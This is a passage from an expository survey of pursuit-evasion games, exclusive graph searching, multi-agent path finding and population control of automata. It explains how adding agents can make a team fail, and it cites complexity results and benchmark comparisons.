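We can repeat the argument to remove as many robbers as we like. If five robbers can win, so can four, three, two or one. Therefore, every team up to some threshold size can win, and no larger team can. The threshold is 0 if no team can win, and under exclusive occupancy it cannot exceed the number of vertices. *Controlling a population* (Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar proof for a controller that steers many identical agents.

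An engineer can therefore start verification with one robber, where the game has the fewest configurations, and add robbers one at a time. If a team cannot win, no larger team can either, so the engineer doesn't need to check the larger teams, which would have taken the most computation.

The proof requires that removing an agent never makes the others' moves illegal. This can fail in problems where agents must maintain a communication link with their neighbours, which Stern and colleagues mention. If three robots form a chain, removing the middle one can cut the other two off from each other, so a move that was legal for three robots may be illegal for two. The proof also requires that the remaining agents have all the information the original strategy uses. If the missing robber was the only one who could see the cop, the others cannot work out what he would have done.

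### When one survivor is enough

The robbers might have an easier goal, where the game continues after an arrest and they win as long as at least one of them stays free. *On the Multi-Robber Damage Number* (2022) studies a game with a similar rule, where the cop removes each robber she catches and the others play on. (The score in that game is the number of vertices that the robbers damage.)

With two robbers, let Caught₁ and Caught₂ be true from the moment a cop catches robber 1 or robber 2. In alternating-time temporal logic, the claim that both can be kept free is

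⟨⟨Robber1, Robber2⟩⟩ G (¬Caught₁ ∧ ¬Caught₂)

and the claim that at least one can be kept free is

⟨⟨Robber1, Robber2⟩⟩ G ¬(Caught₁ ∧ Caught₂)

On the ring of four, the first formula is false and the second is true. One robber starts opposite the cop and the other next to her. If the cop catches the robber next to her, the other robber steps in the same direction around the ring and stays opposite her. If she steps the other way, both robbers also step that way, so all three keep the same relative positions.

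The removal argument fails for the easier goal because the strategy for k robbers guarantees only that one of them stays free, and the cops' moves can determine which one. If that is the missing robber, the cops may catch everyone who is playing.

In a game played on a triangle, the robbers win if at least one of them is still uncaught after the cop's first move. A lone robber loses because every vertex is next to every other. Two robbers win because they can take both vertices the cop doesn't occupy, and the cop can catch only one of them.

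Without the deadline, the cop would catch the second robber on her next move. According to Gromovikov and colleagues, if one cop can win the must-move game on a graph, she can win from any starting position. She can therefore catch the robbers one at a time, ignoring the others during each chase, so adding robbers only delays her win.

This reasoning can fail with several cops, because they may be unable to return to the formation they need. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, every non-diagonal move changes the colour of an agent's square. Two cops who must move every turn will therefore always be on the same colour if they started that way, and on different colours otherwise.

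### Cops can crowd too

On a path of three vertices, a–b–c, with the robber on b and the cops to move, a single cop on a can catch the robber by stepping to b. With a second cop on c, the cops have no legal joint move, because the must-move rule requires both to step to b, their only neighbouring vertex, and exclusive occupancy forbids them to share it. Dropping either rule makes the capture possible again, since one cop could wait while the other moves, or both could step onto b.

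The outcome depends on how the rules treat a team that cannot move. If the designer includes the movement rules in the team's specification, a stuck team violates its specification and loses. If the cops only miss a turn, the robber has to leave b and step onto a cop.

Even if a team loses when it gets stuck, two cops can win on this path by choosing where they start. They start on a and b, which leaves c for the robber. The cop on b then catches him while the other cop steps from a to b. The cops can't avoid the loss this way on a star with three leaves (a centre joined to three outer vertices).

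- **One cop** starts in the centre and catches the robber on her first move.
- **Two cops** start in the centre and on a leaf. The first catches the robber while the second steps into the centre.
- **Three cops** always include at least two on leaves. Both have to move to the centre, so the team has no legal move wherever it starts, and the robber can take the one vertex left.
- **Four cops** cover every vertex, so the robber has nowhere to start.

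If the rules count a stuck team as losing, teams of one, two and four cops win, but a team of three loses. No single threshold separates winning team sizes from losing ones, so an engineer who finds that three cops fail still has to check four. The removal argument does not apply to the cops because the whole team wins with one capture, and the removed cop may be the one who would have made it.

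## Which movement rules cause crowding in pursuit and search games?

Three cops lose on the star with three leaves because every cop has to move and no two may land on the same vertex. Graph theorists have studied these two rules in separate games, so we can see what each does alone. The classic game has neither rule, and an extra cop never hurts there.

Adding robbers to the classic game does not change how many cops are needed, as long as the robbers only try to avoid capture. Carlson, Halloran and Reinhart (2022) explain in *The multi-robber damage number of a graph* that a team that can catch one robber can return to its starting positions and then catch the next, until it has caught them all.

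### Several robbers and the damage they do

Extra robbers matter if they can do harm while the cops are busy. In a version that Cox and Sanaei introduced in 2019, a robber permanently damages a vertex if he ends a round there and the cop does not catch him in the next round. The robbers try to damage as many vertices as possible, and the cop tries to keep the number down.

Carlson and colleagues studied a game in which one cop chases several robbers. On a complete graph, where every vertex is next to every other, the cop can catch one robber per round. With five robbers, the four left after the first catch each damage a vertex, then three do, then two, then one, for a total of ten. In general, s robbers damage s(s − 1)/2 vertices, up to a limit of n − 2 on a graph with n vertices. That limit applies to every graph with at least one edge, because the cop can protect both ends of an edge by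 moving back and forth along it.

Carlson and colleagues also conjectured that the cop can save a third vertex from s robbers if some vertex v has at least s(s − 1)/2 + 2 neighbours. *On the Multi-Robber Damage Number* proves this for graphs without triangles. The cop waits on v until a robber steps onto a neighbouring vertex, catches him and goes straight back. Each trip takes two rounds, and no two neighbours of v are adjacent, so each remaining robber can damage at most one of them during a trip. Over all her trips, the robbers damage at most (s − 1) + (s − 2) + ... + 1 = s(s − 1)/2 neighbours, which leaves v and at least two neighbours undamaged.

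The conjecture is false for graphs with triangles. If two neighbours of v are adjacent, a robber can damage both in one trip, and the number of neighbours needed to guarantee a third safe vertex roughly doubles. Against five robbers, that number is 12 in graphs without triangles and between 17 and 21 in general.

### When everyone must move

The fully active game of Gromovikov and colleagues adds the must-move rule to the classic game. The rule causes no crowding because cops may share a vertex, but it can change how many cops a graph needs. If the classic game needs k cops, the fully active game needs at least k − 1 and at most 2k.

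The fully active game can need fewer cops than the classic game because the robber has to move too. The smallest graph in one family of examples has five vertices: v, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Both a's are adjacent to v and to both b's, and the b's are adjacent to each other. One cop cannot win on this graph under the classic rules. In the fully active game, she starts on b₁, and the robber has to start on v because every other vertex is next to her. When she moves to b₂, he must move to a₁ or a₂, and she can catch him on either.

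At the other extreme, Gromovikov and colleagues prove that for every k of at least 2, some graph has cop number k and fully active cop number 2k. For k = 2, we can build such a graph by replacing each corner of a cube with four copies and joining two copies if an edge of the cube joined their original corners. Two cops can win the classic game on this 32-vertex graph, but the fully active game takes four.

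Three cops fail, which can be proved by colouring the corners black and white so that every step changes colour. At the start, one colour has at most one cop on it. The robber starts on the other colour, at a corner with no cop on it or next to it. Whenever he is about to move, the cops have moved once more than he has, so at most one of them is on his colour.

That cop is the only one who could be next to him after his move. Her corner differs from his in at most two of the three coordinates, so he changes a coordinate in which they agree and ends up three steps away from her. The other two cops are on the colour he is moving to, and vertices of the same colour are never adjacent. One of them might occupy a copy of the corner he wants, but there are four copies and only three cops, so one is always free. In the classic game, a cop can break this pattern by staying put for a turn.

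The difference is smaller on ordinary grids. On a nine-dimensional grid, the classic game needs five cops and the fully active game needs six. If the grid wraps around in every direction, the result depends on whether it can still be two-coloured. With six such directions, the classic game needs seven cops. If any direction has an odd length, the grid has no two-colouring, and seven cops are also enough for the fully active game. If all the lengths are even, the fully active game needs between eight and ten.

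The must-move rule also breaks some standard strategies. Aigner and Fromme proved that three cops can win the classic game on any planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing edges. In their strategy, one cop guards an entire shortest path and sometimes has to wait. Doubling the team gives an upper bound of six cops for the fully active game. *On the Cop Number of String Graphs* (Das and Gahlawat, 2025) reduces this bound to four, even if the robber may wait.

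Their cop guards a path that is the only shortest route between its two ends. When the robber is i steps from a fixed end, she stays on the i-th vertex of the path or the one before it. When his distance stays the same, she steps from one of these vertices to the other instead of waiting.

### One searcher per vertex

Blin and colleagues study exclusive occupancy in graph searching, a different kind of chase. The fugitive is invisible, can move arbitrarily fast and always knows where the searchers are, so he could be anywhere they have not sealed off. An edge is called contaminated if he could be on it, and at the start every edge is contaminated.

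- A searcher clears an edge by sliding along it. An edge is also clear if searchers stand on both of its ends.
- A clear edge becomes contaminated again as soon as a path with no searcher on it connects the edge to a contaminated one.
- The searchers win if every edge is clear at the same moment.

In older versions of the search game, searchers may share a vertex and jump to any other vertex. In exclusive search, only one searcher moves at a time, and she can only slide along an edge to an empty vertex. Banning jumps would matter little if searchers could still share vertices, since a searcher could walk past her teammates to the same place, but when they can't share, a teammate can block her way.

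Crowding happens at junctions. Suppose one searcher stands on a junction to keep gas out of the cleared branches, and a teammate in one of those branches needs to reach the next contaminated one. The first searcher has to step off the junction to let the teammate through. While the junction is empty, gas can flow through it into the cleared branches.

On a star graph with a centre and five leaves, two searchers are enough under the older rules, because one can guard the centre while the other visits the leaves in turn. Under the exclusive rules, three searchers fail and four succeed.

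The four searchers start on four of the leaves. One steps to the centre, which clears the edge she crosses. The edges to her three teammates are also clear, since each now has a searcher at both ends. She then steps to the fifth leaf and clears the last edge.

With three searchers, one in the centre and two on leaves, at most three edges can be clear: the two between searchers and the one the central searcher has just crossed. The searchers on the leaves cannot move because their only way out is through the occupied centre. If the central searcher steps onto one of the contaminated leaves, gas from the other flows through the empty centre and contaminates everything again.

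The same argument shows that a star with n vertices needs n − 2 searchers under the exclusive rules, instead of 2 under the older rules. More generally, a tree that has a vertex with Δ neighbours needs at least Δ − 1 searchers under the exclusive rules. The number needed for a tree with n vertices can therefore grow in proportion to n, whereas under the older rules it grows no faster than log n.

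### How much the rule can cost

Blin and colleagues also prove that if no vertex has more than Δ neighbours and s searchers are enough under the older rules, then (Δ − 1)(s + 1) are enough under the exclusive rules. The proof replaces each searcher in the older strategy with a group of up to Δ − 1. One member stands on the vertex that needs guarding and the others stand on its neighbours, leaving at most two neighbours empty. On the star, this upper bound is 3(n − 2), three times the number actually needed.

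If no vertex has more than three neighbours, exclusive occupancy requires at most one extra searcher. When a free searcher comes up behind a line of guards, the front guard steps forward, each guard behind moves up in turn, and the free searcher fills the last gap, so it never has to pass them. While a junction is briefly empty, the searchers ahead of it and behind it block two of its three branches, so gas from the third cannot spread into the others. A junction with four branches would have two open, and gas could pass from one to the other.

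Adding vertices and edges to a graph can make it much easier to search. A star with ten leaves needs nine searchers, but three are enough if its leaves are placed around a ring of twenty vertices, so that the centre is joined to every second vertex of the ring. One searcher stays in the centre and another stays on a ring vertex that has no spoke. The third starts next to the second and slides all the way around the ring, clearing each spoke on the way. The ring lets the third searcher reach every spoke without crossing the centre.

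So part of a graph can need more searchers than the whole graph, which is impossible under the older rules. Blin and colleagues prove that it is also impossible in trees, where a subtree never needs more searchers than the full tree. Trees have no rings, so adding branches never creates a detour.

Even the best exclusive strategies may also have to let gas back into edges they have cleared. One tree with seven vertices has two junctions, each with two leaves, and a middle vertex connecting the junctions. Two searchers can clear it if they start on the two left-hand leaves. The first walks to the right-hand junction, and the second follows as far as the middle vertex. The first then steps onto a right-hand leaf, which lets gas back into the edge between the middle vertex and the junction. The second walks through the junction to the last leaf, clearing the remaining edges. No strategy for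 two searchers on this tree can keep gas from re-entering a cleared edge.

This makes solutions harder to check. Under the older rules, there is always an optimal strategy that never lets a cleared edge become contaminated again, so its length is at most polynomial in the number of edges and a computer can verify it quickly. That argument doesn't work for exclusive search. For a tree with n vertices, Blin and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the minimum number of searchers in time proportional to n³. *Exclusive Graph Searching vs. Pathwidth* proves that the problem is NP-hard on planar graphs even if no vertex has more than three neighbours, although exclusive occupancy requires at most one extra searcher on these graphs.

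In eternal domination, guards defend the vertices of a graph against an endless series of attacks, and after each attack a guard must be on the attacked vertex. *Eternal Domination in Grids* (Mc Inerney, Nisse and Pérennes, 2018) states that allowing only one guard per vertex never raises the number of guards needed if one guard moves per turn, but raises it on some graphs if all the guards may move.

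### Does an extra searcher ever hurt?

The star shows that exclusive occupancy can raise the minimum size of a team. Whether it also causes crowding is a separate question.

Blin and colleagues show that crowding does not occur on trees. They take any sequence of moves, add a searcher on any empty vertex, and show that the larger team can clear the same edges. They also control where the extra searcher finishes because their theorem about subtrees requires it.

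If we give up that control over her final position, a shorter argument works on every graph. The larger team follows the smaller team's strategy while the extra searcher waits. A conflict arises only when the strategy sends a searcher from a vertex x to the extra searcher's vertex. In that case nobody moves, and the searcher on x becomes the extra one. The edge between the two vertices is clear because both ends have searchers. The larger team always occupies every vertex that the smaller team would, plus one more, so the gas never spreads further than it would with the smaller team.

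In a chase under exclusive occupancy, an extra cop does no harm if the cops may wait, even if they all move at once. If the strategy sends a cop to the extra cop's vertex, she stays where she is, as does any cop who was going to take her place, and so on. The team then occupies every vertex the strategy calls for, plus one. For cops who need only one capture, exclusive occupancy therefore causes crowding only if another rule, such as must-move, stops them from waiting.

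### When a team is too large to fit

The argument fails if every agent has to succeed, because the extra agent then needs its own safe place. Exclusive occupancy limits how many agents can fit, as with the robbers on a ring, even if agents are allowed to wait.

A team with a single shared goal can also be too large if nobody coordinates it. *Computing on rings by oblivious robots* (D'Angelo, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2015) studies robots that must repeatedly clear a ring with at most one robot per vertex. Each robot can see where all the others are and may wait. But the robots are identical, have no memory, cannot communicate and do not agree on which way is clockwise. They also act at unpredictable times, so a robot may move based on an outdated view.

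On a ring of 20 vertices, any team of 5 to 17 robots can do this if their starting arrangement has no symmetry. Teams of 1, 2, 3, 18 or 19 fail, and the case of 4 is open. In general, on a ring of n vertices, where n is more than nine, the largest team below n that works has n − 3 robots.

With n − 1 robots, only one vertex is empty, so only the two robots beside it can move. They see the same arrangement and run the same program, so they make the same choice. If they wait, no robot ever moves, and if they move, both may enter the empty vertex and collide.

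A central controller would clear this ring in one move by sending just one of the two robots into the gap. Only the two edges beside the gap are contaminated at the start. The robot clears one by sliding along it, and the other is then clear because it has a robot at each end. Without a controller, the identical robots cannot agree on which of them should go. With one more robot, for a total of n, every edge has a robot at each end and no robot needs to move.

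## How much free space do cooperating agents need to pass one another?

If no two agents may occupy the same vertex, a team can be unable to reach its destinations even with a central controller, no opponent and permission to wait. When every agent has its own destination, some agents usually have to pass each other. They need empty vertices to do this, and each added agent leaves one fewer.

In multi-agent path finding, every agent must get from its start vertex to its destination. In the version used here, one agent moves at a time, along one edge, to an empty vertex. A plan is a list of such moves. The agents have no opponent to react to, so a plan that gets them all to their destinations is a winning strategy.

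*Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, the Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications* (Kornhauser, 1984) studies this problem with a computer network in mind. Each device can store one packet of data, and a packet can move only to an empty device next to it. The 15-puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a 4 by 4 tray with one gap, is another case of the same problem.

As in the chases where every robber must survive, removing an agent does no harm, but adding one can make the problem unsolvable.

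### Changing places at a junction

To pass one another, agents need both empty vertices and a junction, which is a vertex with at least three neighbours. Three agents on a ring of 100 vertices can circle it any number of times, but their order around the ring never changes, so no two of them can trade places while the third ends up where it began.

*Push and Rotate* (de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen, 2014) describes the standard way for two agents to swap places. Agent R stands on a junction, agent S stands next to it, and two other neighbours of the junction are empty.

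| Step | Junction | S's old place | First side vertex | Second side vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | S | empty | empty |
| R steps aside | empty | S | R | empty |
| S crosses the junction | empty | empty | R | S |
| R crosses to S's old place | empty | R | empty | S |
| S steps back to the junction | S | R | empty | empty |

This takes six moves. If other agents had to shift to make room, they can now reverse their moves, and only R and S will have changed places.

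This exchange is impossible with just one empty vertex. *Non-optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)* (Röger and Helmert, 2012) describes Wilson's 1974 theorem about that case, which covers biconnected graphs, those that stay connected when we delete any one vertex. The theorem implies that half of all arrangements of the 15-puzzle are unreachable. If we colour the tray like a chessboard, each move takes the gap to the other colour, so the gap can return to its corner only after an even number of moves. Each move exchanges the gap with a tile, and an even number of exchanges can't swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. If we remove one tile, the other 14 can reach any arrangement. The same is true of every biconnected graph with two empty vertices, unless the whole graph is a ring.

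### The corridor condition

Agents need more space when a long corridor separates the junctions. For example, consider a graph of 20 vertices, made of two rings of nine joined by a corridor of two more. The corridor meets the left ring at junction J₁ and the right ring at junction J₂. Its length is 3, the number of steps from one junction to the other.

Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis found in 1984 that agents from opposite ends of a corridor can exchange places exactly when its length is at most the number of empty vertices minus two. On this graph, 15 agents leave five vertices empty, so a corridor of length 3 is just short enough. Adding a 16th agent leaves four empty, which makes the corridor too long.

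Suppose there are 15 agents, with A in the left ring next to J₁ and B in the right ring next to J₂. The empty vertices are the two junctions, the two corridor vertices and the other ring neighbour of J₂. A and B can then exchange places in 12 moves:

1. A walks through the corridor and across J₂ to the empty vertex beyond it (five moves).
2. B walks through the corridor to A's old place (five moves).
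3. A steps back across J₂ to B's old place (two moves).

The other 13 agents never move. If a sixteenth agent occupies the empty vertex beyond J₂, A can still walk as far as J₂, but the four empty vertices are then all behind it, so it cannot enter the right ring.

Rearranging the other agents first does not help. When A steps out of its ring onto J₁, it leaves at least one empty vertex behind, and each further step adds another. By the time A reaches J₂, at least four vertices behind it are empty. The agents ahead of A cannot get past it to fill them, so A needs a fifth empty vertex in front of it. By the same count, a corridor of length L requires L + 1 empty vertices behind the agent and one in front, or L + 2 in all.

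An agent that starts on J₁ while the rest of the left ring is full is an exception, because it leaves nothing empty behind it at first. It can cross even with 16 agents on the graph. De Wilde and colleagues therefore assign agents to parts of the graph according to where they can go, and they would assign this one to the right-hand side. (Their introduction measures a corridor by the vertices in it, which would wrongly allow the exchange with 16 agents. Their formal definition counts steps, as here.)

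### Any plan or the shortest plan

With 15 agents, the two-ring graph has about 2 × 10^16 configurations, far too many to search exhaustively. The corridor condition makes that search unnecessary if the graph has at least two empty vertices and is not a simple ring. A program can then determine whether a plan exists by dividing the graph at its long corridors, working out which agents belong to each part, and checking whether every agent's destination is in that agent's part.

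Kornhauser gave a procedure that takes polynomial time for every graph and any number of agents. He also proved that every solvable problem on a graph with n vertices has a plan with at most on the order of n³ moves, and that some problems need that many. Röger and Helmert point out that robotics and AI researchers still described the question as open almost three decades later. One reason was that the 1984 conference paper was only a sketch and often referred readers to a final version that never appeared.

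Finding the shortest plan is much harder. De Wilde and colleagues credit Goldreich with the proof that deciding whether a plan with at most K moves exists is NP-complete. The problem stays NP-complete even if only one agent has a destination and the rest are movable obstacles. In *An Optimization Variant of Multi-Robot Path Planning Is Intractable*, Surynek sketches a proof that minimizing the time until the last agent arrives is also NP-complete when agents can move at the same time.

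### Planning one agent at a time

Because the number of possible joint moves multiplies with every added agent, many planners plan for the agents one at a time. The first agent reserves its best route, the second plans around that reservation, and so on. The planner usually doesn't change a route once it has been reserved.

*Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives a simple case in which planning for one robot at a time fails. Two adjacent robots need to swap places, and there is room to pass a little further along. Each robot alone has a one-step plan, but once the planner has reserved the first robot's step, the second robot has no way around it. A joint plan would send both robots to the open area first, a detour that seems pointless when the planner considers either robot alone. The paper argues that the method is fast because it rules out such plans.

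Planning the agents in a different order helps only sometimes. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) shows that no order works for some solvable problems and exactly one works for others. Even the right order can fail if an agent has two equally short routes and the planner picks the wrong one. So if such a planner finds no solution, that is no evidence that the agents lack space.

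### Push and Rotate

De Wilde and colleagues' algorithm also moves agents to their destinations one by one, but it can move agents that have already arrived and then put them back. It needs at least two empty vertices. It first divides the graph using the corridor condition and reports failure if any agent's destination lies in the wrong part. Otherwise, it sends each agent along a shortest path and clears the way with three operations.

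- **Push:** an agent that has not had its turn yet moves out of the way, towards an empty vertex.
- **Swap:** if pushing fails, or the agent in the way has already arrived, the two go to a junction, exchange places and return.
- **Rotate:** if swaps have displaced a whole cycle of agents, all of them move one step round it.

The order in which agents reach their destinations still matters when one agent's destination is a junction that two agents in another part of the graph need for an exchange. If that agent arrives before the exchange, the algorithm can neither push it away nor swap it with agents from the other part. The algorithm therefore works out which parts of the graph must be finished first. De Wilde and colleagues proved that it then finds a plan whenever one exists, in a number of steps at most proportional to n⁵ times the number of agents.

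Luna and Bekris had claimed the same guarantee for an earlier algorithm, Push and Swap. De Wilde and colleagues found four kinds of solvable problem on which it can fail, and measured how often it succeeded:

| Test graphs | Empty vertices | Solved by Push and Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs of growing size | 2 | 1.17% |
| Square grids, 4 by 4 to 50 by 50 | 2 | 31.9% |
| Random graphs with smaller rings | 2 to 40 | 53.9% |
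| 24 by 24 grids | 2 and upwards | 98.1% |

None of these graphs has a corridor that agents cannot cross. The failures came mainly from how Push and Swap returns displaced agents to their destinations, the step that the rotate operation repairs. Tests on roomy grids would rarely have exposed the fault.

Push and Rotate's strongest competitor was Bibox, an algorithm by Surynek that works only on biconnected graphs. On 24 by 24 grids, Bibox needed about 10% more moves than Push and Rotate with two empty vertices and about 35% more with 40. When agents could move in parallel, Push and Rotate's plans took about 75% as long as Bibox's with two empty vertices and less than 25% as long with 40. De Wilde and colleagues attribute much of that gap to their better method for combining moves after planning.

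Bibox did better on random graphs with long chains of vertices and only two gaps. To swap, two agents in the middle of a chain have to travel to a junction, and the agents between them and the junction have to make way. Bibox avoids most of these trips by filling each chain in the right order. With much more free space, on a video game map with 13,765 vertices and up to 2,000 agents, Push and Rotate's plans were within a few percent of the total length of the agents' shortest paths.

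### Agents with a physical size

So far, an agent has blocked only the vertex it stands on. A real robot has width, so it may also block a nearby vertex or scrape a parked robot as it drives past. Agafonov and Yakovlev (2025) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is NP-hard when agents' size is taken into account (*Multi-Agent Path Finding For Large Agents Is Intractable*).

In *PSPACE-Completeness of Multi-Agent Path Finding for Large Agents*, Zhang, Kamiyama and Yoshiwatari (2026) model each agent as a disk of radius r on a graph in the plane. One agent moves at a time along a straight edge, and its centre must stay at least 2r from the centre of every other agent. They show that multi-agent path finding in this model is PSPACE-complete, even if no edges cross and all the edges are horizontal or vertical.

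The proof encodes a puzzle in which tokens slide along the edges of a graph and no two tokens may be on adjacent vertices. Zhang and colleagues represent some tokens by a short chain of vertices with one gap. When the agents in the chain shift one by one, the gap moves from one end to the other, which represents the token sliding across. An agent at the end of a chain overlaps a vertex of a neighbouring chain, although no edge joins the two, which enforces the rule against adjacent tokens.

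The n³ limit on plan length also no longer applies. If every solvable problem had a plan of polynomial length, a computer could check a proposed plan quickly, and deciding whether a plan exists would be in NP. So unless NP equals PSPACE, some solvable problems with large agents need plans of more than polynomial length.

A designer can avoid this difficulty by spacing out the graph's vertices and edges. If every vertex is at least 2r from every other vertex and from every edge that does not end at it, the disks can collide only in moves that the ordinary rules already forbid. On a square grid, cells at least as wide as the robots are enough, and the polynomial-time test applies again.

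### Agents that refuse to make way

Two agents can swap places at a junction only if both cooperate. An opponent that stops in a corridor can block it permanently, no matter how many vertices are empty.

*Area Protection in Adversarial Path-finding Scenarios with Multiple Mobile Agents on Graphs* (Ivanová, Surynek and Hirayama, 2018) turns this into a game between attackers and defenders on a grid with obstacles. Each attacker has its own target vertex, and the defenders win if no attacker reaches its target. No two agents, whether teammates or opponents, may share a vertex or swap places in one step, but an agent may wait or enter a vertex that another agent is just leaving. Agents cannot push opponents. The defenders know where the targets are, but not which attacker is heading for which.

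Ivanová and colleagues proved that deciding whether the defenders can win is PSPACE-hard. They translate logical formulas of the form "there is an x such that for every a there is a y..." into arenas. Defenders choose the values of x and y by taking the upper or lower of two paths, and attackers choose the value of a the same way. The defenders can hold every target exactly when the formula is true. It is not known whether the problem is in PSPACE. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Path Finding is Intractable* (Ivanova and Surynek, 2021) proves that a related game is EXPTIME-complete. The first team in that game must bring all its agents to their goals, so the second team wins by stopping one of them.

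The experiments used a simpler version of the defence. The hardness result assumes that defenders can keep changing their destinations, as Ivanová and Surynek (2017) state in an earlier version of the paper, but in the tests each defender received one destination at the start. There were three ways to choose it:

- **Random:** go to a random target.
- **Greedy:** go to the nearest target that no other defender has taken.
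- **Bottleneck simulation:** guess the attackers' targets, compute their shortest paths, and look for a narrow gap between obstacles near the busiest vertex. Send enough defenders to fill the gap, then repeat with that gap closed.

Each test had 100 attackers and a limit of 150 moves per team. The table gives the average number of attackers that reached their targets over ten runs in which the attackers and defenders started in separate areas.

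| Map | Defenders | Random | Greedy | Bottleneck simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal rooms | 100 | 39.0 | 40.7 | 10.3 |
| Orthogonal rooms | 10 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 30.2 |
| Ruins | 100 | 9.5 | 33.6 | 11.8 |
| Ruins | 10 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 14.7 |
| Waterfront | 100 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Waterfront | 10 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 14.9 |
| Dark forest | 100 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 61.5 |
| Dark forest | 10 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 |

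On the Ruins map, ten defenders in the right gaps did almost as well as a hundred. The Dark forest map has so many irregular gaps that blocking all the relevant ones is harder than standing on the targets. Bottleneck simulation had the best average in 18 of the 24 settings, including the tests with 50 defenders and those in which the teams started in the same area.

These averages are no guarantee against a cleverer attacker, since all the attackers used one simple method of finding a new route whenever something blocked the old one. Some attackers would probably have failed even without defenders, because they ran out of time or got in each other's way, but there was no such test to show how many.

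In one setting, where the teams started in the same area of the Dark forest, bottleneck simulation did worse with more defenders, letting 38.4 attackers through with 10 defenders and 48.8 with 100. At least if the teams take turns, the cause must be the way the method assigned the extra defenders or chance variation between runs, not the crowding effect. Defenders may wait, so a larger team can always occupy every vertex that a smaller one would, just as with cops who may wait.

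## How large a group can one controller steer?

Most of the teams described so far lost their strategy because the agents ran out of room. A controller can also lose its strategy when agents can share places freely, if it must send them all the same command and each may react unpredictably.

### The yeast experiment

This problem comes from biology. *In silico control of biomolecular processes* (Uhlendorf, Miermont and colleagues, 2015) describes a platform in which a computer controls the production of a protein in living yeast cells. The computer monitors the cells through a microscope and changes the liquid around them in response. *What Population Reveals about Individual Cell Identity* uses a similar set-up, in which a computer-controlled valve selects either normal medium or medium with added sorbitol, which puts the cells under osmotic stress. All the cells get the same liquid, but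 each responds differently.

The computer can keep the average level of the protein, or the level in one chosen cell, near a target. The requirement in Bertrand and colleagues' work on controlling a population is much stricter, because every cell must be in the target state at the same moment, however each one reacts along the way. *Automatic synchronisation of the cell cycle in budding yeast* describes a later experiment with a similar aim, in which a computer changes the growth medium to synchronise the cycles of genetically modified cells.

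### The m-population game

Bertrand and colleagues model each agent as a nondeterministic finite automaton, which has a set Q of states, an initial state, a set of commands, and a list of the states the agent may move to from each state under each command. For a yeast cell, a state could be a level of brightness.

All m agents have the same automaton and start in its initial state. In each step, the controller sends one command to all agents, and the opponent then picks a reaction for each agent separately. The controller sees every agent's state, and it wins if at some moment every agent is in the target state f. Some commands are fatal in some states, meaning they send an agent to a losing state it can never leave. We can assume that agents stay in f once they arrive. If they don't, we add a last command that takes agents from f to a new permanent target and is fatal everywhere else.

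The population control problem asks whether the controller has a winning strategy for every m. For one fixed m, the backward algorithm for Cops and Robbers gives the answer, but there are |Q|^m configurations. As with interchangeable cops, the algorithm only needs to record how many agents are in each state. With 100 agents and six states, this reduces the number of configurations from more than 10^77 to about 97 million. However, winning at one size does not prove that the controller wins at larger sizes.

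A controller that can steer m agents can also steer any smaller group, as with the robbers who all had to survive. If it has a winning strategy for ten agents but only seven are present, it can simulate three more that copy the first real agent. The opponent could have made three real agents behave this way, so the strategy still gathers everyone in f. Therefore, unless the controller can steer groups of every size, there is a threshold above which it has no winning strategy.

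### Scattering the agents

Bertrand and colleagues give an example with M middle states between the start and the target f. The command b scatters the agents, so each one may land in any middle state. Each middle state i also has its own command aᵢ, which takes agents from every other middle state to f but is fatal to agents in state i.

With at most M − 1 agents, the controller wins in two steps. It sends b, which leaves at least one middle state i empty, and then sends aᵢ, which moves every agent to the target. With M agents, the opponent can put one in each middle state. Every aᵢ would then kill an agent, and sending b again only restarts the game, so the controller can never win. The threshold is therefore M − 1. Bertrand and colleagues call M, the first losing size, the "cut-off" in this example, though they also use the word for the last winning size.

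Each extra agent gives the opponent more ways to spread the group, until no single command suits every agent. In Cops and Robbers on the ring, an extra robber had nowhere safe to stand, but here any number of agents may share a state, and no agent's move prevents another's. If the controller could command each agent separately, it could solve the problem for any M by sending each agent a command that is safe for it.

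### Thresholds far larger than the automaton

The threshold in that example is smaller than the number of states, but thresholds can be much larger. *Controlling a random population* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Ohlmann, 2019) gives an automaton in which the controller can steer seven agents but not eight. In each of its three stages, the agents split between an upper and a lower state, and the controller chooses which group goes to the target. The other group moves on to the next stage, or is lost if this was the last stage.

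The controller always sends the larger group to the target. Of seven agents, at least four arrive in the first stage, which leaves at most three. At least two of those arrive in the second stage, and any remaining agent arrives in the third. With eight agents, the opponent can split them four and four, then two and two, then one and one, so one agent is lost at the end. With k stages, the controller can steer at most 2^k − 1 agents, and the automaton needs only 3k + 1 states besides the losing one.

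A controller that can repeat the halving without limit wins with any finite number of agents. Bertrand and colleagues' splitting gadget allows this, because the group that does not go to the target returns to the start. Gathering m agents takes 2⌊log₂ m⌋ + 2 steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so 100 agents take 14 steps.

Adding a clock made of agents makes the threshold finite but enormous. The clock is a binary counter with two states for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. At the start, the opponent places an agent in the 0 state of every bit and sends the rest to the splitting gadget. Every command now acts on both the counter and the gadget, and only the command that raises the counter by one is safe. Once every bit is 1, any further command of this kind makes the controller lose.

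The controller therefore has to finish halving the group before the clock runs out. With n bits, the controller has about 2^n steps, enough for about 2^(n-1) halvings. Each additional halving doubles the size of group it can handle, so the threshold is doubly exponential in n, while the number of states is only 2n + 7. The opponent needs just one agent for each bit. If the opponent leaves a bit empty, the controller can keep resetting the lower bits, and the clock never runs out.

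| Example | States | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One scattering command with 28 middle states | 30 | 27 |
| Ten stages of halving | 31 | 1,023 |
| Repeated halving with a ten-bit clock | 27 | More than 10^150 |

Testing small groups therefore gives little assurance about large ones. In the last example, a controller that had never failed with a billion agents would still be unable to steer a large enough group. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the threshold, when finite, is at most doubly exponential in the number of states. In principle, we could check group sizes one by one up to that bound, but this would take at least doubly exponential time.

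### Every finite group, but not an infinite one

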